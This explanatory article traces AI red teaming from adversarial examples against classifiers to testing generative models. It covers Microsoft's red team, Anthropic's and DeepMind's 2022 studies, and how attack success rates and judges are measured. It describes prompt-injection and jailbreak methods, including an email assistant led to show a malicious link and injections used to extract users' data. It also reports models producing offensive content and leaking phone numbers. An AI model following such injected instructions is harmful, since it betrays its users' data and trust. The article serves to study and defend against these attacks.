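# How red teaming changed when generative AI was released to the public

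## How machine learning was tested before generative AI

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. In artificial intelligence, the practice changed a good deal from 2022 on, when companies released programs to the public that generate text and images on request. Before then, people who deliberately attacked machine learning systems mostly tried to make a classifier mislabel an input. Afterwards they also had to look for harmful content and for harm to ordinary users and people who had never used the system, and they had to keep looking after release.

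Red teaming began in the military. During the Cold War, the US armed forces used designated "enemy" teams to challenge their own strategies and expose weaknesses before a real enemy could, according to a World Economic Forum account cited by WTOP (2026). Computer security adopted the practice early. The CyberWire reports that the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against its Multics operating system, and that his report the next year described a method of breaking in that is still the basis of penetration testing. The US standards institute NIST now defines a red team as a group authorized to simulate attacks on an organization's systems.

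What a red team can do to a machine learning system depends on the system's output. Classical machine learning systems, such as spam filters, malware detectors and face-matching programs, sort or score their inputs. Those that sort are called classifiers, and they always answer with one of a fixed list of labels. A generative model produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, which is usually a written request. Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and image generators turn a description into a picture. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between "predictive" and "generative" AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, and note that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications.

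### The classical test

Most of that older testing goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes to a picture too slight for a person to see could change an image classifier's answer. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In the example given in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an altered photograph of a panda looks the same as the original, but the network gives a different answer.

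Stated exactly, the test is short. Let x be an input, which to the computer is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. Let y be its correct label and f the classifier. The tester looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, where the size of d is at most e.

For images, researchers commonly define "size" as the largest change to any single pixel, so e is the most any pixel may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to doing such tests properly, points out that the right measure depends on the task. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. The maker of a malware detector may also care about only one kind of mistake, which is letting a malicious file pass as harmless.

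Testers search for failures deliberately because random inputs can miss rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An adversary looking for that failure might find it quickly.

### A worked example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that tiny changes to the inputs can make even the simplest kind of model, a linear classifier, give the wrong label. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It gives one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below.

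Changing the input from x to x + d changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·d, where w is the list of weights and the dot means "multiply item by item and add". To lower the score as far as the cap allows, the attacker changes every number in the input by the full amount e, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Each change then lowers the score, so with n numbers and weights that average m in size, the score falls by e × m × n.

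Take a classifier with 10,000 inputs, enough for a grey picture 100 pixels square, and weights averaging 0.02 in size. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The score moves by

0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.

A picture that scored +1 now scores −1 and gets the wrong label, though each pixel contributed only 0.0002 to the change on average. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.02 in size, noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift of 2.

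Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. The model misread 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones. The cap was 0.25, which made the changes easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. Neural networks are not linear, so the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error grows as each input changes, and takes the same kind of step. The method needs one pass of a standard calculation, and it made one type of neural network misread 89.4% of altered digits.

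### Access, and the score at the end

An attacker has to see inside the model to compute a gradient directly. Researchers call complete knowledge of the model and its internal numbers white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only send inputs and look at the answers, sometimes a limited number of times. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add a grey-box case for attackers who know some of the details.

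Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with white-box access even where real attackers won't have it. They borrow the reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that attackers will learn how the system works. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data, so an attacker without white-box access can develop examples on their own model and use them against the target.

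The usual score is robust accuracy, which *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes as the percentage of test items that the model still classifies correctly after an adversary has altered them within the cap. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, so robust accuracy against that attack rose from 10.6% to 82.1%.

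Robust accuracy is meant to describe the worst case, but the true worst case is usually infeasible to compute. Testers instead attack as hard as they can and report the accuracy that remains. That figure applies only to the attacks they used, and a better attack can only lower it. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because researchers kept finding, soon after defenses were published, that most had been tested incompletely. They advised testers to design new attacks against each specific defense, because running existing attacks with default settings gives very weak evidence that a defense works.

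Researchers could still argue about all this productively because of how the test was designed. The right answer was known in advance, so nobody had to debate what counted as a failure. The rules limited how much an attacker could change an input, so two laboratories could attack the same model under the same conditions. The result was a single number, which anyone could compare with last year's. Carlini and colleagues stress that a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable, and a claim in this form can be refuted by a single attack that stays within the limit and drives accuracy below the stated figure. They admit that the small-change rule is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails under so narrow a rule will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

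None of those features fully applies to a generative model. A request for a story or a picture has no single correct answer, and whether a paragraph is harmful can depend on who is reading it and why. The attacks also have different names. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model reads material that contains hidden instructions, such as a web page, and follows them as if its user had given them. Neither attack has to stay within a small distance of an original input.

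### How little of it reached industry

By 2020 researchers had produced a large literature on adversarial examples, but companies had made little use of it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for security. All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure those systems. The figure in the paper's introduction is 25 of 28, which fits only if the three government bodies that gave no proper answer are also counted as lacking tools. Five organizations had working knowledge of the field. Six, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

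The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most harm. Ten respondents picked poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and six picked theft of the model. Two picked adversarial examples, despite the large amount of research on them. Attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" to one security analyst, whose daily worries were targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

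The sample of 28 organizations was small, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and included no startups. But 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, which one would expect to be better prepared than average, so organizations in general were probably no better prepared. Red teaming itself barely came up. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined it as an independent security team exploiting a system by any means possible, credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry, and said others had not explored the area. That is a little odd, since Microsoft dates its own AI red team to 2018.

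*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a later and larger survey of 139 practitioners, found a milder version of the same result. It found that attacks on machine learning, including attempts to get past a classifier, did occur in practice, but respondents seemed more worried about other security problems, such as botnets and failures of access control. Fewer than a third said they knew anything about adversarial machine learning.

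Raff and colleagues argue that most companies had their priorities about right, because a robust model is hard to justify when attacks are rare. Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its inputs are attacks, every attack on it succeeds, and all mistakes cost the same. Then the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy drops by less than 0.95 percentage points (0.95 × 0.01), to no lower than 94.05%. This leaves out training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model. The result changes if a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake, as it might when a fraudster takes out a loan and moves the money abroad.

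*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from universities and industry, argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems and that security staff have therefore neglected research on adversarial machine learning. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a phishing website detector that a security company had in use. In July 2022 alone, the detector had flagged about 9,000 pages as uncertain and needing human review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small set of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

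In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of how phishing pages work.

This isn't proof, because an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a really good adversarial example would be hard to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether the claim in their paper's title was true and answered that they could not prove it yet. But Evtimov and colleagues had reached much the same view from different evidence, after a team with full access examined deployed systems with millions of users. They judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. The weak points they found were often in the ordinary code that combined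 the outputs of several models, where no test of a single model would have caught them.

It is still unclear whether real attackers use gradients, and research on gradient-based attacks continues. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies gradient-guided attacks to a detector in real use, but acknowledges that a real attacker might succeed through random trial and error. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that monitor networks for intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

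### Gender Shades and Tay

In well-known cases before 2022, released systems had been tested for harm to people and a text-producing system had failed in public.

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were already selling to classify faces as male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to be better balanced by sex and skin color than existing test sets, and compared error rates between groups.

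| Classifier | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Anyone reading only the first column would have thought all three products were fairly good. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer quality in the African photographs explained the gap. They repeated the comparison on the South African photographs alone, which matched the European ones in resolution and included people of many skin tones, and the gap remained.

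Like the classical test, this one used labeled pictures and produced an error rate. But it involved no attacker and no altered pictures, and outsiders ran it on products that were already on the market. The people at risk were those in front of the camera, who might never have chosen to use the software.

Tay was further from the classical pattern. Microsoft released this experimental chatbot on Wednesday, March 23, 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry" for its offensive tweets. Tay learned from its conversations, and Twitter users had fed it material that led it to produce racist messages. Raff and colleagues class this as poisoning by ordinary people and remark that it was hardly an adversarial attack in the research field's technical sense. Nobody had computed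 anything, and robust accuracy would not have helped predict the incident, because a tweet has no correct label to compare it with.

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain why so many of their interviewees ranked poisoning as the top threat. One financial technology firm, whose software recommended products to customers, cited Tay as an example of what it feared.

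## One team before and after: Microsoft, 2018 to 2026

Microsoft's AI red team tested classifiers in its first years and generative models later, so its history allows a comparison within one organization. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team's own account of its work, says that Microsoft officially established the team in 2018, out of earlier red teaming at the company. The team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who also led the 2020 survey of 28 organizations, gave the same year in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. That date is better supported than 2019, the year given in CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him.

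### What broke when GPT-4 arrived

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team at first mostly looked for traditional security flaws and tried to make classifiers mislabel inputs (known in security as evasion). Siva Kumar told CSO that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating nation-states and "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that break into a network and stay there. The team published its process, its tools and a taxonomy of the failures it had found.

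The team then got early access to GPT-4, a language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. According to Siva Kumar's column, this was before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," he told CSO. The attacks his team had developed against earlier systems no longer worked, and its taxonomy and processes were no use either.

Neither account specifies which tools failed or how, but the design of the classical test may explain the failures. A program built to flip a classifier's label can't detect success against a language model, because the model's output isn't a label. Gradient methods also typically need white-box access, which most commercial systems don't offer.

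Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they rarely needed gradients, and that basic techniques often worked as well and sometimes better. The team also searched Reddit, Discord and other sites for jailbreaks that people were sharing. Siva Kumar writes in his SC Media column that handwritten prompts were rampant and that strings computed by an algorithm did not show up at all. A forum search would miss any attacker who keeps a good method private, so this is evidence about common attacks but not much evidence about the best ones.

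Siva Kumar's claim that the team had to start all over again is probably a little too strong, since traditional security exploits still dominate, according to the same column. The methods for fooling classifiers failed, but ordinary skills for breaking into software stayed useful, as one of the team's later cases shows.

### System, actor, techniques, weakness, impact

The team now describes each failure in five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain them with an imaginary attack on an assistant that summarizes email.

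| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Techniques | What the actor does, step by step | Sends the user an email containing a prompt injection |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model has trouble telling instructions from material it should only summarize |
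| Impact | The harm that follows | The assistant shows a malicious link, which could steal the user's data or install malware |

The classical test also fits the scheme, but nearly every row is filled in beforehand. The system is a single classifier, the actor is an attacker, the technique is a change smaller than the cap, and the impact is a wrong label. With a generative model, the testers have to fill in the rows themselves before they can start.

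Microsoft's testers first ask what could go wrong in the real world and then work back to how it might happen, because a team that starts from a favorite attack may end up with a clever result that harms nobody. The possible harms depend partly on where a company uses the model. The same language model could help someone write stories or summarize patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary is far more dangerous.

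Which attacks are worth trying also depends on what the model can do. Large models can often read encodings that small models can't, so an attack that hides instructions in encoded text may work on a large model but not on a small one. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the team found that the larger models generally followed instructions better. That makes a model more useful, but it may also make the model more likely to follow the instructions in a jailbreak.

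The biggest change from the team's early work is in the actor, the person the team imitates. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that their scheme does not assume ill intent, and that the team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bryan (2024), one of the team's leaders, lists this in conference slides among the differences from traditional red teaming, which emulates real-world adversaries. Siva Kumar told CSO that the team calls a third kind of actor "a teenager with a potty mouth". This person wants the system to misbehave and has plenty of time, but no particular skill.

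A company can ban a scammer's account or block suspicious requests, but neither measure helps when the system fails on a legitimate request from the kind of customer it was built for. The company can fix that failure only by changing how the system responds.

### More than 80 operations

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. The count leaves out its first three years, so its work in the classical period is known mainly from its own descriptions. In March 2026, the public total for Siva Kumar's team was still "more than 100" products, according to El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026), although the team had tested at least one major new model in the meantime.

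SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the split by type of product:

| Type of product | Share |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
| Plugins | 16% |
| Copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) | 15% |

About three quarters of the products were therefore applications with a model somewhere inside, and only a quarter were models on their own.

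The aims of the operations also changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate security failures, such as stolen data or passwords, from safety failures, meaning illegal or harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. In 2021 the team focused mainly on application security. It then increasingly looked for safety failures, particularly after ChatGPT appeared and Microsoft began to build language models into its own products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. The paper charts the safety and security shares for each year but doesn't give percentages. Because the total amount of testing was also growing, security work didn't necessarily shrink as the safety share rose.

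Speed became a problem. In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Tech Brew (2022) reported that red-team projects at Microsoft and Google typically took one and a half to three months. At that pace, 80 operations would take 120 to 240 months of work. To fit them into the 46 months from January 2021 to October 2024, the team would have had to run about three to five at a time throughout, and demand was probably uneven.

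### Three of the team's cases

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail. In two of them, an attacker got a model to do something it should have refused to do. One attacker put malicious instructions into a picture, and the other connected a language model to speech software to make an automated telephone-style scammer. The other three operations are further from the usual idea of an attack on AI.

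One concerned an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files, which had a known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. This type of flaw lets an attacker make a company's server send requests for them, including to internal machines that outsiders cannot reach. Here an attacker could have exploited it by uploading a specially made video file, and might then have gained further privileges inside the system. A security tester from 2010 would have recognized the flaw at once, but a tester who only typed prompts into the model would never have found it, because it was in FFmpeg.

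In another case, the team had a tester play a user in distress to see how the conversation with a chatbot developed. In his SC Media column, Siva Kumar mentions people who have lost a pet or are feeling unwell, and warns that a badly tested assistant could make their distress worse or give them bad medical advice. Such users aren't trying to get past any safeguards. The right answer is also hard to define, because an accurate reply can still hurt and refusing to talk might be the worst response of all. How chatbots respond to these users became a pressing question outside the laboratory with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

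In the third case, testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations, such as a secretary and a boss at work, without saying whether they were men or women, so the generator had to choose. The testers ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand.

*Gender Shades* counted classifiers' errors, but a single generated picture of a male boss is not an error. Any fault lies in the proportion of men across many pictures, and testers have to decide what proportion is acceptable. They could choose an even split or the actual share of men among bosses, for example, but measurement can't settle that choice because it is a question of values.

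### Why one trial proves little

The 50 repetitions were necessary because a generator usually gives a different answer each time. Suppose that it draws the boss as a man exactly half the time. A tester could then learn nothing from one picture of a male boss, and even four in a row would happen by chance once in 16 attempts. But 40 or more men in 50 pictures would happen only about once in 84,000 attempts, so a tester who saw that could be confident that the generator favored men. Smaller biases are harder to detect, because with 50 pictures and a true share near one half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

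The same reasoning applies to attacks. An ordinary classifier gives the same input the same label every time, so one success shows that an adversarial example works. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO that the same attack on a generative model might work 1, 10 or 90 times in 100. Testers therefore have to measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated rule for judging success.

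If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
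| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record that it didn't work, but an attacker who tries it a hundred times will probably get through. The tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even if all 299 fail, the result shows only that the success rate is probably below 1%, and a much lower rate can still cause regular failures in a product with millions of users.

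The formula is only a starting point because real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt should do better than the table suggests, while one who loses their account after five suspicious requests will do worse. Some systems can also be set to always give the same answer to the same prompt, and the tester then has to vary the wording.

### What the team automated

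A few people can't type three hundred attempts at each of several hundred attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the number of products and the wider range of harms had made fully manual testing impractical. Their solution was PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which Microsoft released to the public in 2024. It can write prompts, run an attack over many turns of conversation and score the replies. It can also use one language model to attack another, which researchers had already tried in 2022.

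The largest published example is the test of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. El País reports that the team used PyRIT to generate more than two million conversations in which an attacking model spent days trying to trick GPT-5. The newspaper does not give the number of successful attacks, so the figure shows how much the team tried but not how well GPT-5 resisted. The figure also cannot be used in the formula above, which covers repeated tries at the same approach, because the conversations explored many different ones.

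Automation on this scale also requires a judge, a person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. At one conversation a minute, one person would need about 17 working years to read two million, so software must have sorted nearly all of them. In January 2025 Microsoft considered language models capable of recognizing hate speech and explicit sexual content, but less reliable in specialized subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical or biological weapons. A missed failure could also do the most damage in those subjects.

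The company therefore kept people for three kinds of judgment. Experts assess specialized content. People who know a language and its culture decide what counts as harmful in that culture, since most training data and safety tests are in English. People also judge how a reply would feel to the person receiving it, as in the case of the user in distress. Microsoft described the same division to El País in March 2026. The need for experts looks the least permanent, because models have become much better at medicine and cybersecurity since early 2025 and may soon be able to judge content in those fields, if they can't already. It is less clear whether better models will also be better at telling what upsets people in a particular country.

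The team hired accordingly and now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, Siva Kumar told CSO. A group that attacked malware detectors would have had no obvious job for any of them. The bioweapons specialist can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon or only sounds as if it would. Siva Kumar also wrote in an SC Media column that the team is fluent in 17 languages and includes military veterans and people who have been in prison.

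### Is the team still looking too narrowly?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the field has strayed from the original purpose of red teaming, which was to help an organization question its own plans. In their view, AI companies have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in models. They want both "micro-level" red teaming, which tests the model, and "macro-level" red teaming, which follows a system through seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and whom the project might hurt.

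The charge of looking only at models is mostly wrong about Microsoft's team. Three quarters of the products on its list were applications. The video case had nothing to do with the model's behavior. In another operation, the testers used prompt injections to discover which internal functions an application had, got it to write a script that called them, and used the script to extract users' private data. A test of the model alone would have shown none of this. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that most testing is in English and that testers often know little outside their technical field. The team's languages and recent hires are a reasonable answer to both complaints.

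But Bullwinkel and colleagues use "system" to mean the complete application, while Majumdar and colleagues also include the organization that builds it, including its incentives and the assumptions behind its plans. The five-part scheme doesn't cover a bad decision to build something in the first place. All five published cases start with an existing system, a practice that Majumdar and colleagues say misses the point.

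Microsoft can partly defend itself by pointing to the break-fix cycles it recommends, in which testers attack a system, developers repair it and the testers attack again, over several rounds. This brings red teaming into development, when changes take less work. It still doesn't examine the original idea for the product, and it's doubtful that red teaming should. If red teaming includes every critical question anyone might ask about a product, from the choice of data to the decision to retire it, it becomes hard to distinguish from good management. A narrower team at least has a clear task, and others can check whether the team completed it.

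A red team that joins a project late has the most influence if it can stop the launch. Siva Kumar told El País that Microsoft releases no high-risk AI system without an independent test, and that a product with serious unresolved risks waits until they are resolved. "Independent" presumably means independent of the people who built the product, since the red team is part of Microsoft. The team finds the problems, and the product's developers have to fix them. Microsoft would not tell the newspaper how many people work on the team or whether the team has ever delayed a product, so outsiders cannot tell how much power it has in practice. If it has often delayed launches, it has real power over what Microsoft sells. If it never has, either the developers fix everything in time or the team has little power in practice.

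In July 2026 Microsoft conceded part of the criticism. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* said that many of the most dangerous failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply, and announced an External Red Team Alliance. The company gave 18 university laboratories on six continents unrestricted funding to continue their own AI safety research. It is also assembling a network of outside specialists to join tests where its own staff lack the necessary knowledge.

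The sums are modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size. If all 18 laboratories got that much, the total was $450,000. The gifts leave researchers free to choose their questions but don't give them a right to examine Microsoft's products before release. The specialists in the network may be able to examine products before release, though it is unclear from the announcement whether they will be free to publish what they find.

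## The first large red-teaming experiments on language models, 2022

Two studies from 2022, both finished before ChatGPT's release, showed how to red-team a language model on a large scale. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to attack another, an approach Microsoft later built into PyRIT. Anthropic, an AI company, paid hundreds of people to attack its models by hand. Neither group had correct labels to check the results against, so each had to find another way to decide what counted as a failure.

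### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States, most recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something offensive or harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

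Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores answers for harmlessness.

The workers didn't know which assistant they were talking to. There were twelve, in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) and four kinds:

| Kind of assistant | How it worked | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that had seen one example conversation | 5,152 |
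| Prompted | The same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and the preference model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewarded the model for answers that the preference model scored highly | 7,871 |

The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised the researchers because the same 14 examples had made models less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. The workers could change their approach during a conversation, which may have made their attacks harder to resist than the fixed prompts.

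Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and only according to their harmlessness scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend. The harmlessness scores are weaker evidence, because RLHF trains a model to raise them. In the later paper *HarmBench*, which introduced a standard test for comparing attacks and defenses, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) also found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

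To find out whether people agreed on what counted as a success, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They called this level of agreement "poor to fair".

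The set of attacks also had weaknesses. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers reused fill-in-the-blank templates, which let them finish more paid tasks. Nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character on request, a type of attack missing from the published data. When a worker asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers couldn't be sure that the worker knew enough to tell whether the answer was dangerous.

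### DeepMind's loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to catch the sort of oversight that had sunk Tay. They argued that handwritten tests cost too much to cover enough ground. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters, and their method had three steps:

1. Gopher, in the role of attacker, writes questions. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list.
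2. The chatbot answers each question.
3. A classifier estimates whether each answer is offensive. This was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

In the first run, the classifier flagged 18,444 answers to 500,000 questions, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human attackers. Ordinary users could therefore have encountered some of these failures without trying to provoke them.

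Perez and colleagues then improved the attacker by showing it questions that had worked, training it on them, or using reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing offensive answers. With the strongest version of the reward, more than 40% of its questions drew such answers. But the attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Judged by success rate alone, this attack would have seemed the best, although the earlier, less successful questions were far more varied.

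Some failures were easy to trace. A joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, and developers could remove it before training the next model.

The researchers also looked for leaks of private information. They had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, did the same for other personal details, and searched the answers for text in the right format.

| Type of information | Answers containing it | Different items | Items also in the training data |
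|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |

About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention and poison control. The chatbot sometimes gave them in the wrong context, and in one conversation it gave a hospital's number as its own. Such a mistake can harm the hospital's staff and callers who can't get through, even if they have never used the chatbot.

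In a separate check of the original 500,000 answers, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. For 821 of those, the passage appeared only once in that data.

Two more experiments looked for failures that no single answer would reveal. In one, Gopher named thousands of groups of people and wrote questions about them, so that the researchers didn't have to guess which groups the chatbot might treat badly. Some of the suggested groups, such as gnomes, were useless. The chatbot was offensive more often about majority groups, such as white men, which Perez and colleagues blamed on the instructions its developers had given it. In the other experiment, the two models held whole conversations. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as an adversarial conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

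### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers now usually report such results as an attack success rate. For a forbidden behavior y, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

attack success rate = (1/N) × [c(f(x₁), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)].

Here x₁ to x_N are the test prompts, f(x) is the model's output, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. A judge of generated text makes mistakes, unlike the judge in the classical test, which only had to compare the model's label with the correct one.

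Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are truly harmful. The judge catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it sorts them as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged outputs are harmful. The reported success rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, the same judge would flag 500, and 95% of those flags would be correct. False alarms therefore distort the result most when attacks rarely succeed. As developers make their models safer, the judge's errors may account for a growing share of the reported success rate.

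The general formula is in Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft. If a is the true success rate, t the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and w the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = t × a + w × (1 − a).

A tester who knows t and w can calculate the true rate, a, as (reported rate − w) / (t − w). In the example, (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 gives 1%. But the result is sensitive to errors in w. If the tester believed that w was 4% when it was really 5%, the formula would give 2.1%, about double the true rate.

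Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models' outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The reported attack success rates are still 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless outputs, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless outputs.

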